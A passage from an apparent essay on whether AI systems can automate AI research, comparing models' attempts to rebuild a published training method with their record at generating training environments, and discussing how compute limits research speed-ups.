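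The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt. Neither fully matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. So even with the right idea, the models had trouble making it work.

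AI does better when the goal is narrower. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a training script with an AI model's help. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. Speeding up known methods is useful, but it won't produce the new kind of learner Byrnes has in mind.

#### Building environments

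AI has a better record at building environments. Models have written thousands of working tasks, and training on them has raised scores on tests that people wrote. Owen and Bye themselves list dataset creation among the things AI can already do. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in pretraining data look like work that automated researchers could do by trial and error, changing the data, training a model and checking whether it improves.

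The difference makes sense because a new environment only has to work and suit the model being trained to be useful, and a lab can check both with a modest number of attempts. A new training method has to beat the best existing one, and showing that takes many full training runs.

Compute limits both kinds of work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

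labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Ten times as much research labour, from people or AIs, then makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same. METR had credited AI with 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because AI help gives a company a reason to buy more compute for experiments. Neither figure separates work on environments from work on architectures.

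AI therefore seems more likely to relieve the shortage of environments first, for work that a computer can simulate and grade. The evidence is only moderate. Epoch AI's test was much harder, because its agents had to manage a whole research project, whereas the models that write environments work within pipelines that people designed. The test also covered only one training method and no architectures, and the labs have stronger models than the ones it used. A fairer test would give one agent the same 3,000 hours of chip time to design a system for generating environments, and then compare that system with SPADE or another human design that the agent had never seen.

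The ranking doesn't apply to work that an AI has to learn from slow real-world results. A better learning algorithm would need fewer of those results, so for this kind of work it could arrive before adequate environments do.
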